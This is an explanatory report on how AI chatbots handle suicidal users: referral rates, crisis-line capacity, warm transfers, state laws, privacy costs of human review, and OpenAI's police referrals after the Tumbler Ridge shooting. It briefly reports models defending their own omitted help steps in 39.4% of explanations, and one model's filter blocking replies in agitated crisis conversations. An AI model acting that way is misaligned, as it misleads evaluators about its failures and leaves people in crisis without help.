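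In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinicians wanted it to take towards getting the user help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, took this to mean the models never directed those users to a hotline. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, 77% of the replies named a crisis line or emergency service. The model offered no route to human help at any point in only 5.5% of the conversations. Since 5.5% of 35.3% is about 2%, roughly 98 of the imaginary 100 would be offered some route to a human.

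The missing steps still matter because a general suggestion to "reach out to someone" is easier to ignore than a specific phone number. The best model missed a step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6%. Replies to people already acting on their thoughts scored hardly better than replies to people still planning.

The 35.3% also leaves out the crises that models didn't fully recognise. Models met all the recognition criteria in 36,337 of roughly 53,500 conversations, so about a third never entered the calculation. One model, as its provider served it, returned no text, and therefore no referral, in 7.5% of conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which the user grew more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

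Some omissions may have been deliberate, in a sense. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own failed replies beside a reply that met the criterion, and asked which was better to send. When the failed reply lacked a step towards help, the models defended the omission in 39.4% of their written explanations. The researchers don't settle whether the models or the clinicians were right, and some clinicians might agree that a given conversation didn't need a hotline number yet.

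Companies also add crisis banners that don't depend on the model's reply, but these can fail too. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's online collection of published tests, includes one in which a consumer health chatbot showed its banner in only 4 of 14 invented cases involving suicidal thoughts.

### Whether the person acts on it

Far more people drop out at the next step. The best evidence comes from Koko, the peer support service that later tested AI-written replies. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied people who had posted on Koko about their problems in August and September 2017. A classifier screened the posts for signs of crisis, and trained moderators decided the uncertain cases, taking 77 seconds on average. Together they identified 1,580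 people.

All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then went on using Koko as usual. In the treatment group, Koko's software first asked how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of common reasons for not calling:

- 53.1% said they just wanted to chat
- 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police
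- 30.7% thought their thoughts were too intense
- 19.7% did not trust professionals
- 13.7% had no phone.

People who chose a reason saw a reply of two or three sentences. Those who worried about the police, for instance, read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. The researchers left out another common reason, that the person wasn't really in danger and could cope alone. They couldn't tell whether this was a misconception, and contradicting someone who was right might have put that person off.

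Koko sent a follow-up question at least five hours later. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a crisis service. That is one extra person for every 11 who got the additional messages, which is a good result given that the messages cost almost nothing.

However, only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up. If none of the others had used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for every 23. The results are also self-reported, and Morris co-founded Koko.

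The control group got a plain list of services, which is roughly what most chatbots offer. Between 16% and 40% of the group used a service, depending on what the participants who didn't respond did. At those rates, about 16 to 39 of the 98 people who got a referral would act on it.

Among the trial's follow-up respondents who had said they weren't likely to use a service, 43.3% had used one after all, so an operator shouldn't treat a first refusal as final. About three times as many people reported using Crisis Text Line as reported using a suicide hotline. Koko's users were mostly young and had come to a text-based service, so older people might choose differently. But a chatbot's users are also typing, so a phone number alone may be the option they like least.

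### Later trials

There are few other trials. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review of 24 studies of easily accessible help, included only three on messages sent to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk.

*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) tested a longer message on social media users whom the platforms had flagged and referred to Koko. One group got the 988 number, and the other got a one-minute interactive exercise. Later, 78% of the exercise group said they had used the resources they received, compared with 39% of the other group. The exercise group also felt less hopeless ten minutes later. The difference in use is large, but the question covered whatever each group had received, so it doesn't show that twice as many people spoke to a counsellor.

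The Dutch suicide prevention service, 113, tried Koko's approach on its own website. About 3,800 people a month take its anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who did not expect to contact the helpline. Half read a message addressing their reason for not contacting it, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, and the rest read general advice.

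The tailored message made no clear difference to how many people followed the link to the helpline. Among people who finished, 33.1% of those who read it followed the link, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. But readers of the tailored message said they were more likely to make contact later. The reason people chose most often was that their problems weren't serious enough, which is close to the one Koko had decided not to address.

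Both groups followed the link far more often than the website's usual visitors. The rates were 20% and 24% even when everyone who dropped out was counted as not following it. The last screen had just two buttons, one to exit and one for the helpline, and this may have mattered more than the wording above them. The participants had volunteered for a study, so they may also have been more willing than most people to follow the link.

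The least encouraging result comes from ResourceBot, an automated version of the Koko messages for people in research studies. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. ResourceBot appeared on their phones whenever they rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10. This happened 221 times, across 36 people. They responded 87% of the time, but nobody reported using a crisis service afterwards.

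Zero out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, which is still well below Koko's. The low threshold probably explains some of the difference, since a person who rates their intent at 2 may reasonably decide not to call. Repetition may also explain some of it, since people saw ResourceBot about six times on average, whereas Koko's users saw their messages once, soon after posting about a crisis. The reasons people gave ResourceBot most often were that the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things alone, and that calling took too much time or effort.

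### Whether a counsellor answers

In the United States, a person who acts on a referral usually contacts the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres with federal, state and private funding. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happens next.

The caller chooses a service from a menu, such as the Veterans Crisis Line or help in Spanish. The network then uses the phone's approximate location to send the call to a local centre, where staff know the nearby clinics and the mobile crisis teams that can visit people. If nobody answers within two minutes, the call goes to a national backup centre. Texts and chats go to a backup centre after five minutes. The backup centres work only in English, so Spanish speakers stay in the queue until someone answers.

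| Channel | Contacts in September 2025 | Share answered | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 460,264 | Rose from about 83% to about 90% | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Text | 119,747 | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes |
| Chat | 92,936 | 70% to 99%, depending on the month | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

The last two columns cover July 2022 to September 2025. A later GAO report found much the same for the year to September 2025, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026). Phone waits were steady, but text and chat waits varied widely.

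If 90% of the people who act get an answer, 14 to 35 of the original 100 reach a counsellor. The other 10% hang up or lose the connection, and GAO notes that some of them may have changed their minds.

In February 2024, 11% of callers and 9% of people using chat left before anyone answered, compared with only 0.2% of those who texted, according to the official statistics in *performance metrics* (2024). But someone who texts can put the phone down without disconnecting, so the texting figure may leave out people who had stopped waiting by the time a reply came.

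Text is also the channel under the most strain. The number of texts rose by 260% in just over three years, compared with 87% for calls. Text conversations last longer than calls, so each counsellor becomes free less often. Some states also don't staff their text and chat services around the clock. This is a problem for chatbot referrals because chatbot users are probably more inclined to text than to call.

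The answer rate for calls also varies by state, and in September 2025 it ranged from about 57% to 100%. Some callers who aren't answered in their state go to a national backup centre, so a low rate doesn't always mean that nobody answered. The monthly tables in 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) count these callers separately from those who gave up. But counsellors at a backup centre know less about what help is available near the caller.

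### What the counsellor does

A crisis counsellor normally asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. If so, the counsellor asks whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, when they might act and whether they have tried before. The answers determine how urgently the counsellor responds. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a simple version called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", which people without clinical training can learn. They mention a suggestion that chatbots could take on this limited role, asking the question and directing people to care without trying to provide it themselves.

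The conversation is the main help for most callers. The counsellor may also work through a safety plan, a short list the person can use when suicidal thoughts return. It usually covers the warning signs, things they can do alone to cope, people and places that offer distraction, people they can ask for help, and ways to keep anything they might use to hurt themselves out of reach. A chatbot could help write such a list, but a counsellor can notice when someone agrees to a step they plainly don't intend to take.

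Counsellors can then refer the person to a local clinic or offer a follow-up call. The federal agency that oversees 988 published requirements for follow-up in April 2024. A follow-up call requires the person's agreement and a working phone number, and someone who confided in a chatbot to stay anonymous may be unwilling to share their number.

If a counsellor believes that someone's life is in immediate danger, they can call emergency services, which may send police or an ambulance. The 988 network's policy is to seek cooperation first and to send help without consent only as a last resort. Its administrators say that fewer than 2% of calls lead to emergency services. That rate is some reassurance, but with about 414,000 calls answered in September 2025, it could still mean up to about 8,300 cases in a month, so callers who fear this outcome have some reason to. 988 receives only a caller's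 approximate location, so a counsellor who wants to send an ambulance may have to persuade the caller to give an address.

The Dutch service 113 answers phone calls and chats at all hours, and had more than 151,000 such conversations in 2022. It also offers a self-help course and brief online therapy, which people can start if they don't want to talk that night. Because its services are anonymous, 113 can't tell which of the people who took its test later called. To find out whether its referrals to 113 had worked, a chatbot operator would have to ask its users.

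Evidence that crisis lines themselves work is weaker than their central place in safety policies suggests. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a review of research published up to May 2018, accepted surveys and administrative records with no comparison group. Such studies can show that callers felt better by the end of a call, but not how they would have felt without it. Stronger evidence would be very hard to get, because researchers could not ethically keep suicidal people from reaching a counsellor.

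### Cold referrals and warm transfers

After a cold referral, the counsellor knows nothing about the conversation with the chatbot. The adult in the invented case has typed for forty minutes and must now start again with a stranger, when explaining anything is an effort. They may leave out the most important detail because they are tired or because it was easier to tell a chatbot.

With a warm transfer, the chatbot would ask permission, connect the person to a counsellor and keep talking until the counsellor had replied. It would also send a short note that the person could read and change first. A useful note would include:

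- the words that caused concern and when the person wrote them
- the person's answers about suicidal thoughts, plans and means
- where they are, whether anyone is with them and how to reach them if the connection drops
- what has helped before, and whom they trust
- what the chatbot has already suggested, including anything it got wrong
- what the person has refused, such as a call to their parents.

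The note has to be short, because a counsellor could not have read much of Sophie Rottenberg's log while she waited. But a language model would have to write the note, and it could leave out a crucial remark or describe a passing thought as a plan. The counsellor would need to check the important points with the person.

In an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, published in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), Ursula Whiteside suggested that in an acute crisis a chatbot could offer to connect the person to 988 and give them steps for lowering their stress while they were on the line. She also argued that chatbot companies should help pay for crisis services, so that humans are ready "to take direct handoffs".

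Most chatbots still offer only a cold referral, which is instant, costs nothing and doesn't require the company to share anyone's messages. A warm transfer would require an agreement with a crisis service, and the 988 network isn't set up to receive people this way. According to GAO, every contact begins with the person calling, texting or opening a chat themselves. A company would also have to decide who is responsible if the connection fails halfway. Voss notes that no standard framework defines a responsible handoff from an AI to a human or how to measure its results. Voss also cites Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, who has said it is unclear who follows through on referrals or whether the handoff works.

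Some users would refuse a transfer, however well it worked, because they prefer talking to the AI. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists this among the companies' unsolved problems.

Some intermediate steps are easier to set up. Therabot's button could connect people to a crisis service without their having to dial. A chatbot could also help the person write two or three sentences to paste into a text to 988, so they wouldn't have to find the words again. Neither step needs an agreement with anyone, and the person still controls what the counsellor learns. The chatbot could then ask whether they had got through and, if not, suggest another channel. Koko's follow-up question came hours later, but one after ten minutes would reach people who were still waiting or had just given up.

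### What the crisis-protocol laws require

Several states now require companies to have a plan for these moments. New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025 and covers AI companions, meaning chatbots that act like a friend or romantic partner. Lopopolo reports that these chatbots must detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to a crisis hotline. The state's attorney general can fine an operator $15,000 a day for failing to comply, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

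California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. It also covers companion chatbots, but defines them as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. That definition might include some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must have and publish a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include showing users who express suicidal thoughts a notice that refers them to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue.

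Other states, including Rhode Island, have followed, and Lopopolo notes that versions of California's rules have appeared in bills across the country. In the first three months of 2026, legislators in 36 states introduced more than 70 bills on chatbots, though most were mainly about telling users they were talking to a machine.

The New York and California laws require a referral but not human involvement. An operator can comply by showing a phone number, even if nobody at the company reads the conversation and nobody at the crisis line answers. The laws also don't require a warm transfer, a follow-up question or any payment to the crisis services that receive the extra calls. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis notices they issued. Those counts will show roughly how often the problem arises, but not whether users reached a counsellor.

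A better rule might require operators to ask a sample of users, some hours after a referral, whether they tried to reach anyone and what happened. Koko did this in 2017 by sending anonymous users a simple notification. The answers would be incomplete, as Koko's were, but they would at least measure whether referrals lead to help.

State laws can also conflict. Illinois forbids AI to detect mental states in therapy, while New York requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal talk. A product that counted as both therapy and companionship would have trouble obeying both laws with one design. Partnership on AI warns that some mandates may contradict one another or lack supporting evidence. The duty to refer has better support than most, since the Koko trial suggests that a fair number of people use the services on a plain list. No trial has shown that a notice after every worrying message does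 more good than one well-timed offer.

### The case against referring everyone automatically

An automatic referral can be wrong in ways that a human helper would notice. The simplest error is giving a number that doesn't work where the person lives. The 988 line serves people in the United States and Canada, and a chatbot may guess the country from the language someone writes in. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assume American services, so a model could score well on their test and still send a user in Nairobi or Manchester to a line they can't reach.

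Lists of crisis lines also go out of date. In 2017 Koko's software sent Americans with eating disorders to the National Eating Disorders Association, which closed its helpline in 2023. Until July 2025, 988 had a service for LGBTQ+ young people, which received 69,571 contacts in its last full month. Congress has since directed the government to restore it, and officials were still working on that in March 2026. A chatbot with older training data might tell a teenager to choose a menu option that no longer exists. An operator can avoid this by keeping the list outside the model and having someone check it regularly.

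It is harder to decide whether a chatbot should repeat a referral. More than half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat, and ResourceBot's repeated offers led to no reported calls. A user who has already declined the number twice may take a third offer as a sign that the chatbot isn't listening. Yet safety tests can encourage repetition. DistressBench's judges gave credit only for the final reply, and in 21% of the longer conversations that missed a step towards help, the model had mentioned a route to help earlier but not in its final reply. Some of these omissions may have been mistakes, and others tact. If the number stays visible on the screen, the chatbot doesn't have to repeat it and can respond to what the person has just said.

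Chatbot referrals could also overload the crisis line. The 988 network received about 157,000 contacts a week in September 2025. Suppose chatbots refer 200,000 Americans a week, a fifth of the million people in the earlier staffing example. If 16% of them contact 988, which is Koko's lower estimate, they would add about 32,000 contacts, increasing its workload by a fifth. If 40% do, they would add 80,000, increasing it by about half. Some would have contacted 988 anyway, but the network already struggles with sudden increases. When texts surged in the summer of 2024, average waits grew longer and fewer people got an answer. If a sensitive classifier refers many people who aren't in danger, those who are may wait longer.

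This argument supports better-targeted referrals and more money for crisis lines. It doesn't support withholding the number, which a person in immediate danger should see even when the queue is long. But someone who writes that they feel like a burden may need a direct question first, and the answer would show whether they need a crisis line, a doctor's appointment or some company.

The strongest objection to referral comes from people who have already tried these services. Saltz and Leibowicz report that sending emergency services can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Someone whom police once took to hospital in handcuffs after a call for help won't find the same number reassuring. Other people refuse referral in advance. Whiteside told Frances that the instructions that make ChatGPT act as the therapist Harry include a request not to refer the user to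 "any professionals or outside resources".

A chatbot shouldn't simply obey that request, because some of the people who make it are among those in greatest danger. But repeating the number is unlikely to change their minds. The chatbot could ask what happened last time and offer an option that avoids the same problem. A person who dreads phone calls might accept a text line. Someone who fears the police might accept Trans Lifeline, a peer-run service for transgender people that doesn't call emergency services without the caller's consent. Others might agree to message a sister or let a trusted contact know. If someone refuses all of these, they are still talking only to the chatbot, and the quality of its next reply matters more than whether it includes a number.

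## What each timing costs in privacy

Some people refuse every offer of human help because they don't want anyone to know how they feel. Even oversight that works perfectly takes away some of their privacy, since a stranger reads what they meant only for a machine. When the operator brings strangers in largely determines how much they read and about how many people.

### Who reads what

If a human must approve every reply, someone reads every conversation. In the earlier example, 150 of a service's 100,000 users are at serious risk in a given week. Reviewers would read the messages of about 667 people for each one at serious risk, and most of those people would be asking about things like recipes or tax returns. A clinic that requires approval only for treatment plans exposes much less, and the clinician who reviews them already has the patient's records.

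With live escalation, staff open only the conversations that software flags. The classifier in the example produced about 1,134 alerts, of which 135 were real, so staff would read about eight people's conversations to find each person at serious risk. The stricter threshold would reduce this to about two, but the classifier would then miss 30 more people in danger.

Post-hoc review can expose anything from a few totals to someone's entire history. Better targeting protects privacy and saves time because reviewers can find the same failure by reading far fewer conversations.

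| Oversight | What people read | Users exposed per week, out of 100,000 | Users exposed for each one at serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every reply | Every conversation | 100,000 | About 667 |
| Live escalation, sensitive threshold | Flagged conversations | 1,134 | About 8 |
| Live escalation, strict threshold | Flagged conversations | 205 | About 2 |
| Review of 1,000 users chosen at random | Their conversations | 1,000 | About 667 |
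| Aggregate analysis | Totals and descriptions of groups | None directly | None directly |

These counts don't show how much reviewers learn about each person. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time. They need that history to recognise indirect signs of danger, but a false alarm can therefore expose weeks of someone's conversations. Software also scans everyone's messages to produce the alerts, which some users will mind even if no employee reads their messages.

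Privacy also depends on who reads the conversations. Grow Therapy lets only designated quality reviewers and the client's own therapist read individual conversations, as Scult and colleagues explain. Even this restricted access could feel intrusive to a client who has been telling their therapist that everything is fine and might rather have a stranger read the truth.

### The case for waiting until the person asks

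An operator could avoid most of this exposure by bringing in a human only when the user asks for one. The best argument for this is that people who know they are being watched may stop writing about what the reviewers are looking for.

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested part of this argument in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). They recruited 239 adults to be interviewed by an animated character. It asked about topics such as sleep, and it nodded and offered sympathy as they answered. The researchers told some participants that a computer ran the character, and others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. In both groups, a person controlled the character in some interviews and software controlled it in the rest.

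Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged and made less effort to give a good impression. Neither result depended on who actually controlled the character. One participant who had heard about the operators complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The differences were modest and only just statistically significant, and the researchers excluded more than a third of the people they recruited, including those who hadn't believed what they were told. They also measured how comfortable people felt about disclosing rather than how much they disclosed. A University of Southern California news release describes a related article led by Lucas, in which people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. Gratch and colleagues also cite a 1973 study in which people answered questions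 about suicidal thoughts more honestly when a computer asked them.

Surveys of less sensitive subjects have had similar results. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* (2015), people admitted more undesirable behaviour to automated interviewers than to human ones, and more in text than by voice. The effect varied by question. For example, automation reliably affected answers about how often people drank, while text reliably affected answers about smoking and the number of sexual partners.

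When someone reads a conversation may also matter. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people write an answer on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope, so the interviewer never sees it. They answer more honestly, even though they know someone will read the sheet later. If chatbot users react similarly, a review the next day would inhibit them less than a reviewer watching live. But a survey answer doesn't usually lead to a phone call or a visit from the police, and chatbot users may fear those consequences more than embarrassment.

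Other experiments have had different results. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots. They wrote more to the one introduced as a research assistant called Sam than to the one introduced as a chatbot, although most suspected that both were machines. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) similarly found that AI outperformed humans at establishing closeness only when it was labelled as human.

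These results can be reconciled. Sam offered company and asked about fairly neutral subjects such as work and personal goals, whereas a reviewer reading a conversation about suicide offers no company. None of these experiments tested a chatbot whose users knew that a stranger might read their messages if software flagged them, so the size of the effect under that kind of oversight is unknown.

It would be wrong, and probably unwise, for an operator to hide its reviewers, even though this could presumably keep people talking, since only the participants' beliefs mattered. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) discusses a similar dilemma for crisis services that use AI, where telling people can reduce their trust but hiding it does more harm if they find out. A person who discovered that employees had secretly read their darkest messages might not confide in anyone again.

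A second argument for user-initiated contact is that some people say nothing because they fear a visit from the police or a forced stay in hospital. Trans Lifeline removes that fear by not calling emergency services without the caller's consent. Neville adds that its support is always led by humans and not shaped by machine learning. Unlike most chatbot users, callers therefore know who is listening and what that person will do.

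Someone who asks for a human is also more likely to answer the phone. In an Australian survey that Neville cites, members of the public and users of the crisis service Lifeline overwhelmingly preferred a real person to an automated system, and about half said they would be less inclined to contact the service if they learned it used any automation. These people expected humans to staff a crisis line. Many chatbot users, however, have chosen to talk to a machine, and an uninvited call from a human overrides that choice.

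### When the person doesn't ask

But the people in greatest danger often don't ask for a human to get involved. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts for months without asking it to involve anyone else. A person in psychosis may see no reason to ask, and a child may not know that they can. If an operator's software has detected that someone may die tonight, doing nothing because they haven't requested help protects their privacy but may let them die.

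Suppose that 100 people in danger would write about it if nobody were watching, and that 20 of them would ask for a human. In the earlier invented example, live escalation got help to 57% of people whose conversations showed danger. At that rate, it would reach more people than waiting for them to ask, unless monitoring led about 65 of the 100 to stop writing about their danger.

But if escalation got help to only 25%, it would lose its advantage once 20 people fell silent. The comparison also leaves out what the silent people lose, since a chatbot can't respond to a danger they don't mention or offer them a crisis number. An operator with slow reviewers and no way to contact its users therefore has a much weaker case for reading their conversations than a clinic that can call within minutes.

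A chatbot can combine the two approaches by asking whether the person would like to talk to a human, explaining who would read what, and reserving uninvited contact for the most serious cases. This wouldn't completely satisfy either side, because people may still get a call after refusing, and no one will call those who hide how serious their situation is.

### When companies tell the police

The most drastic disclosure is to the police, and OpenAI treats violence and suicide differently. It notifies law enforcement when reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to others. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Its April 2026 policy again mentions police referrals only for harm to others.

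Teenagers are an exception. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

It makes sense to treat the risk of an attack differently from the risk of suicide. The possible victim of an attack hasn't agreed to the risk and may not know about it. A suicidal user is the person the company wants to protect as well as the person whose privacy it would breach, and armed police at the door may make things worse for them. The distinction is less helpful when someone is a danger to both themselves and others.

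Altman also argued that conversations with AI deserve legal protection like that for talks with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for threats to life and other serious dangers. Futurism, in an article on public anger at the police referrals, wrote that the referrals seemed to contradict similar remarks by Altman. The two are compatible in principle, since doctors' confidentiality has exceptions too. But ChatGPT users never meet the reviewer who applies the exceptions, so they can't ask that person what they are, as patients usually can with a doctor.

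### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The account's messages referred to gun violence, and employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Logic. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

On 10 February 2026 the attacker killed their mother and half-brother at home, then killed five students and an education assistant at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. The attack injured another 27 people. Global News reported that the police learned of the banned account only after the shooting.

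OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account.

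A requirement that danger be imminent was always likely to exclude an attack eight months later, though this is easier to say after eight deaths. O'Leary dated the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had probably adopted them before the shooting, but there is no mention in the letter of any attempt to recheck accounts that reviewers had banned under the old criteria.

The ban may also have made the danger harder to detect. The attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. Banning someone stops the chatbot from helping them on that account, but it also ends the conversation in which they might have revealed more.

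Software had raised an alert and people had reviewed the case, so the user had already lost their privacy, but that loss made nobody in Tumbler Ridge safer. No one knows whether a police visit in June would have prevented the attack.

Courts may now decide what OpenAI owed the victims. Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in April and 30 more in September, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*, a Korean legal column by the lawyer 정 (2026). *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province also sued over the company's failure to notify the authorities. British Columbia wants to recover its public costs and get a court order changing how OpenAI handles dangerous conversations. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended telling the police, but management decided only to suspend the account. OpenAI denies that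 particular executives took part in the decision.

정 points out that a company that screens conversations and has people review them may carry more legal responsibility than one that never looks, which gives companies an awkward incentive not to look. Under Korean law, a company that does review conversations could face a privacy complaint if it reports a user and a negligence claim if it doesn't. The column recommends settling in advance who decides and by what criteria, and keeping a record of each decision that nobody can alter. That would also help users reported by mistake find out why.

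### After the threshold moved

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is about one referral for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say how many led to arrests, how many concerned people who posed no danger, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

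A referral can lead to the user's detention. Rijo relays a BBC report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

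The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man lost nearly two months of freedom over what he typed to a chatbot. Either way, investigators should see the chatbot's replies too, because a remark can mean something quite different if the chatbot suggested it first. Disclosing more of the conversation is therefore fairer to the user in this situation.

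OpenAI has promised a report on its safeguards every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, argues that such voluntary commitments need to be backed by enforceable duties. It also mentions talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which might improve the decisions but would mean more people read those conversations.

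Experts interviewed by BetaKit were more cautious. One questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", and another warned that policies written in response to a horrific crime may not prevent the next one. Their caution is reasonable, particularly for suicide. If a duty to report violence also covered self-harm, it would confirm the fear of being reported that already keeps some people silent.

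### What happens to the conversations later

Governments can demand whatever an operator has kept, so a reviewer may not be the last person to read a conversation. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data from 84 accounts in response. It received 146 in the following six months, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are tiny for a service of that size, but someone who confided about illegal drugs to get help could find those messages used as evidence.

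Operators may also find commercial uses for conversations. In 2022 reporters revealed that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised data from its crisis conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had spun off. Loris was to use the data to build customer service software and share the profits with the charity. Neville explains that Crisis Text Line did not sell the data and meant the arrangement to fund its work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a watchdog group, condemned the arrangement as a breach of public trust, and Crisis Text Line soon ended the data sharing.

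The objection was partly to what the conversations were used for, so anonymising them didn't resolve it. People had written to a counsellor for help getting through the night, and few were in a state to read terms of service. A chatbot operator that keeps conversations for safety review could face the same objection if it later used them to train a product or sell advertising.

Individual helpers can leak conversations too. Neville interviewed volunteer counsellors at Crisis Text Line, and one described pasting excerpts of real conversations into ChatGPT to get ideas for a reply. The person in crisis had no way of knowing that another company now held their words. An operator that hires thousands of reviewers will need software that prevents this as well as a rule against it.

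### Ways to expose less

Asking for consent in advance is the fairest way to limit the intrusion, because the user decides while they can still think clearly. Trusted Contact works this way for adults. It doesn't cover people who haven't enrolled, who may include those who most need it.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact leaves the transcript out of the notice it sends to a user's friend. This doesn't weaken detection, since a reviewer has already read the conversation, but it makes it harder for the friend to judge how urgent the situation is. Users could choose what the notice includes when they enrol. Some would probably let a reviewer add one sentence about urgency, while others would sign up only if the notice revealed nothing.

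When an operator restricts access, fewer people read each conversation. OpenAI says its reviewers work within secure systems and have limited access to user information. But a small group of reviewers can develop shared blind spots, and outsiders can't easily check their decisions. A small team also has longer queues, so if access is too restricted, reviewers may read a conversation too late to help the person.

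Removing names before review has a more obvious drawback, because reviewers can't contact anyone they find in danger, as in the Ash audit. An operator could instead give reviewers the text without the name, and let a second employee reveal the person's identity to them only if the danger looks real. Reviewers might still miss a detail that the software had removed, such as the name of the person the user was afraid of.

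Deleting conversations quickly protects people from leaks and later demands for the records, but it destroys the history reviewers need to interpret weak warning signs. Under a 30-day limit, a reviewer in April could not have read what Adam Raine allegedly wrote in December. The operator could delete the words but keep the date and severity of each flag. Reviewers would still have seen the number of flags rising, but not the messages that triggered them.

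OpenAI's safety summaries are another compromise, because they are short notes kept for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI found that the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more for privacy, because a summary that wrongly records a plan to attack someone could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations. A reviewer may no longer have the original words needed to correct the error.

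### Looking at groups instead of people

Aggregate analysis exposes the least. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses language models to summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group without identifying details. Analysts study the descriptions instead of reading the conversations. An operator could use such a system to find that many users ask about extreme diets, or that a new version of its chatbot agrees with users' delusions more often than the old one.

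Rare failures are much harder to find this way. To avoid describing an identifiable person, such a system has to leave out very small groups. If it required at least 200 conversations in each group, a failure that occurred in 100 of a million conversations would be merged into a larger, more ordinary one. Lowering the minimum would reveal more failures but make it easier to guess who was involved.

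A stricter method, differential privacy, adds random noise to published counts so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person is in the data. If each person can change a count by at most one, a common version adds noise with a standard deviation of

√2 / *ε*

where a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. With *ε* at 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. A true count of 2,000 would barely change, but a true count of 20 could easily appear as 6 or 34. An operator tracking a common fault such as flattery could accept that error, whereas one looking for the 20 dangerous conversations its classifier had missed could not.

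Aggregate data can show that a thousand people a week are writing about suicide without getting a referral, and engineers can then correct the chatbot for everyone. But even perfect aggregate data doesn't identify those people, so helping one of them tonight still requires somebody to read what that person wrote.
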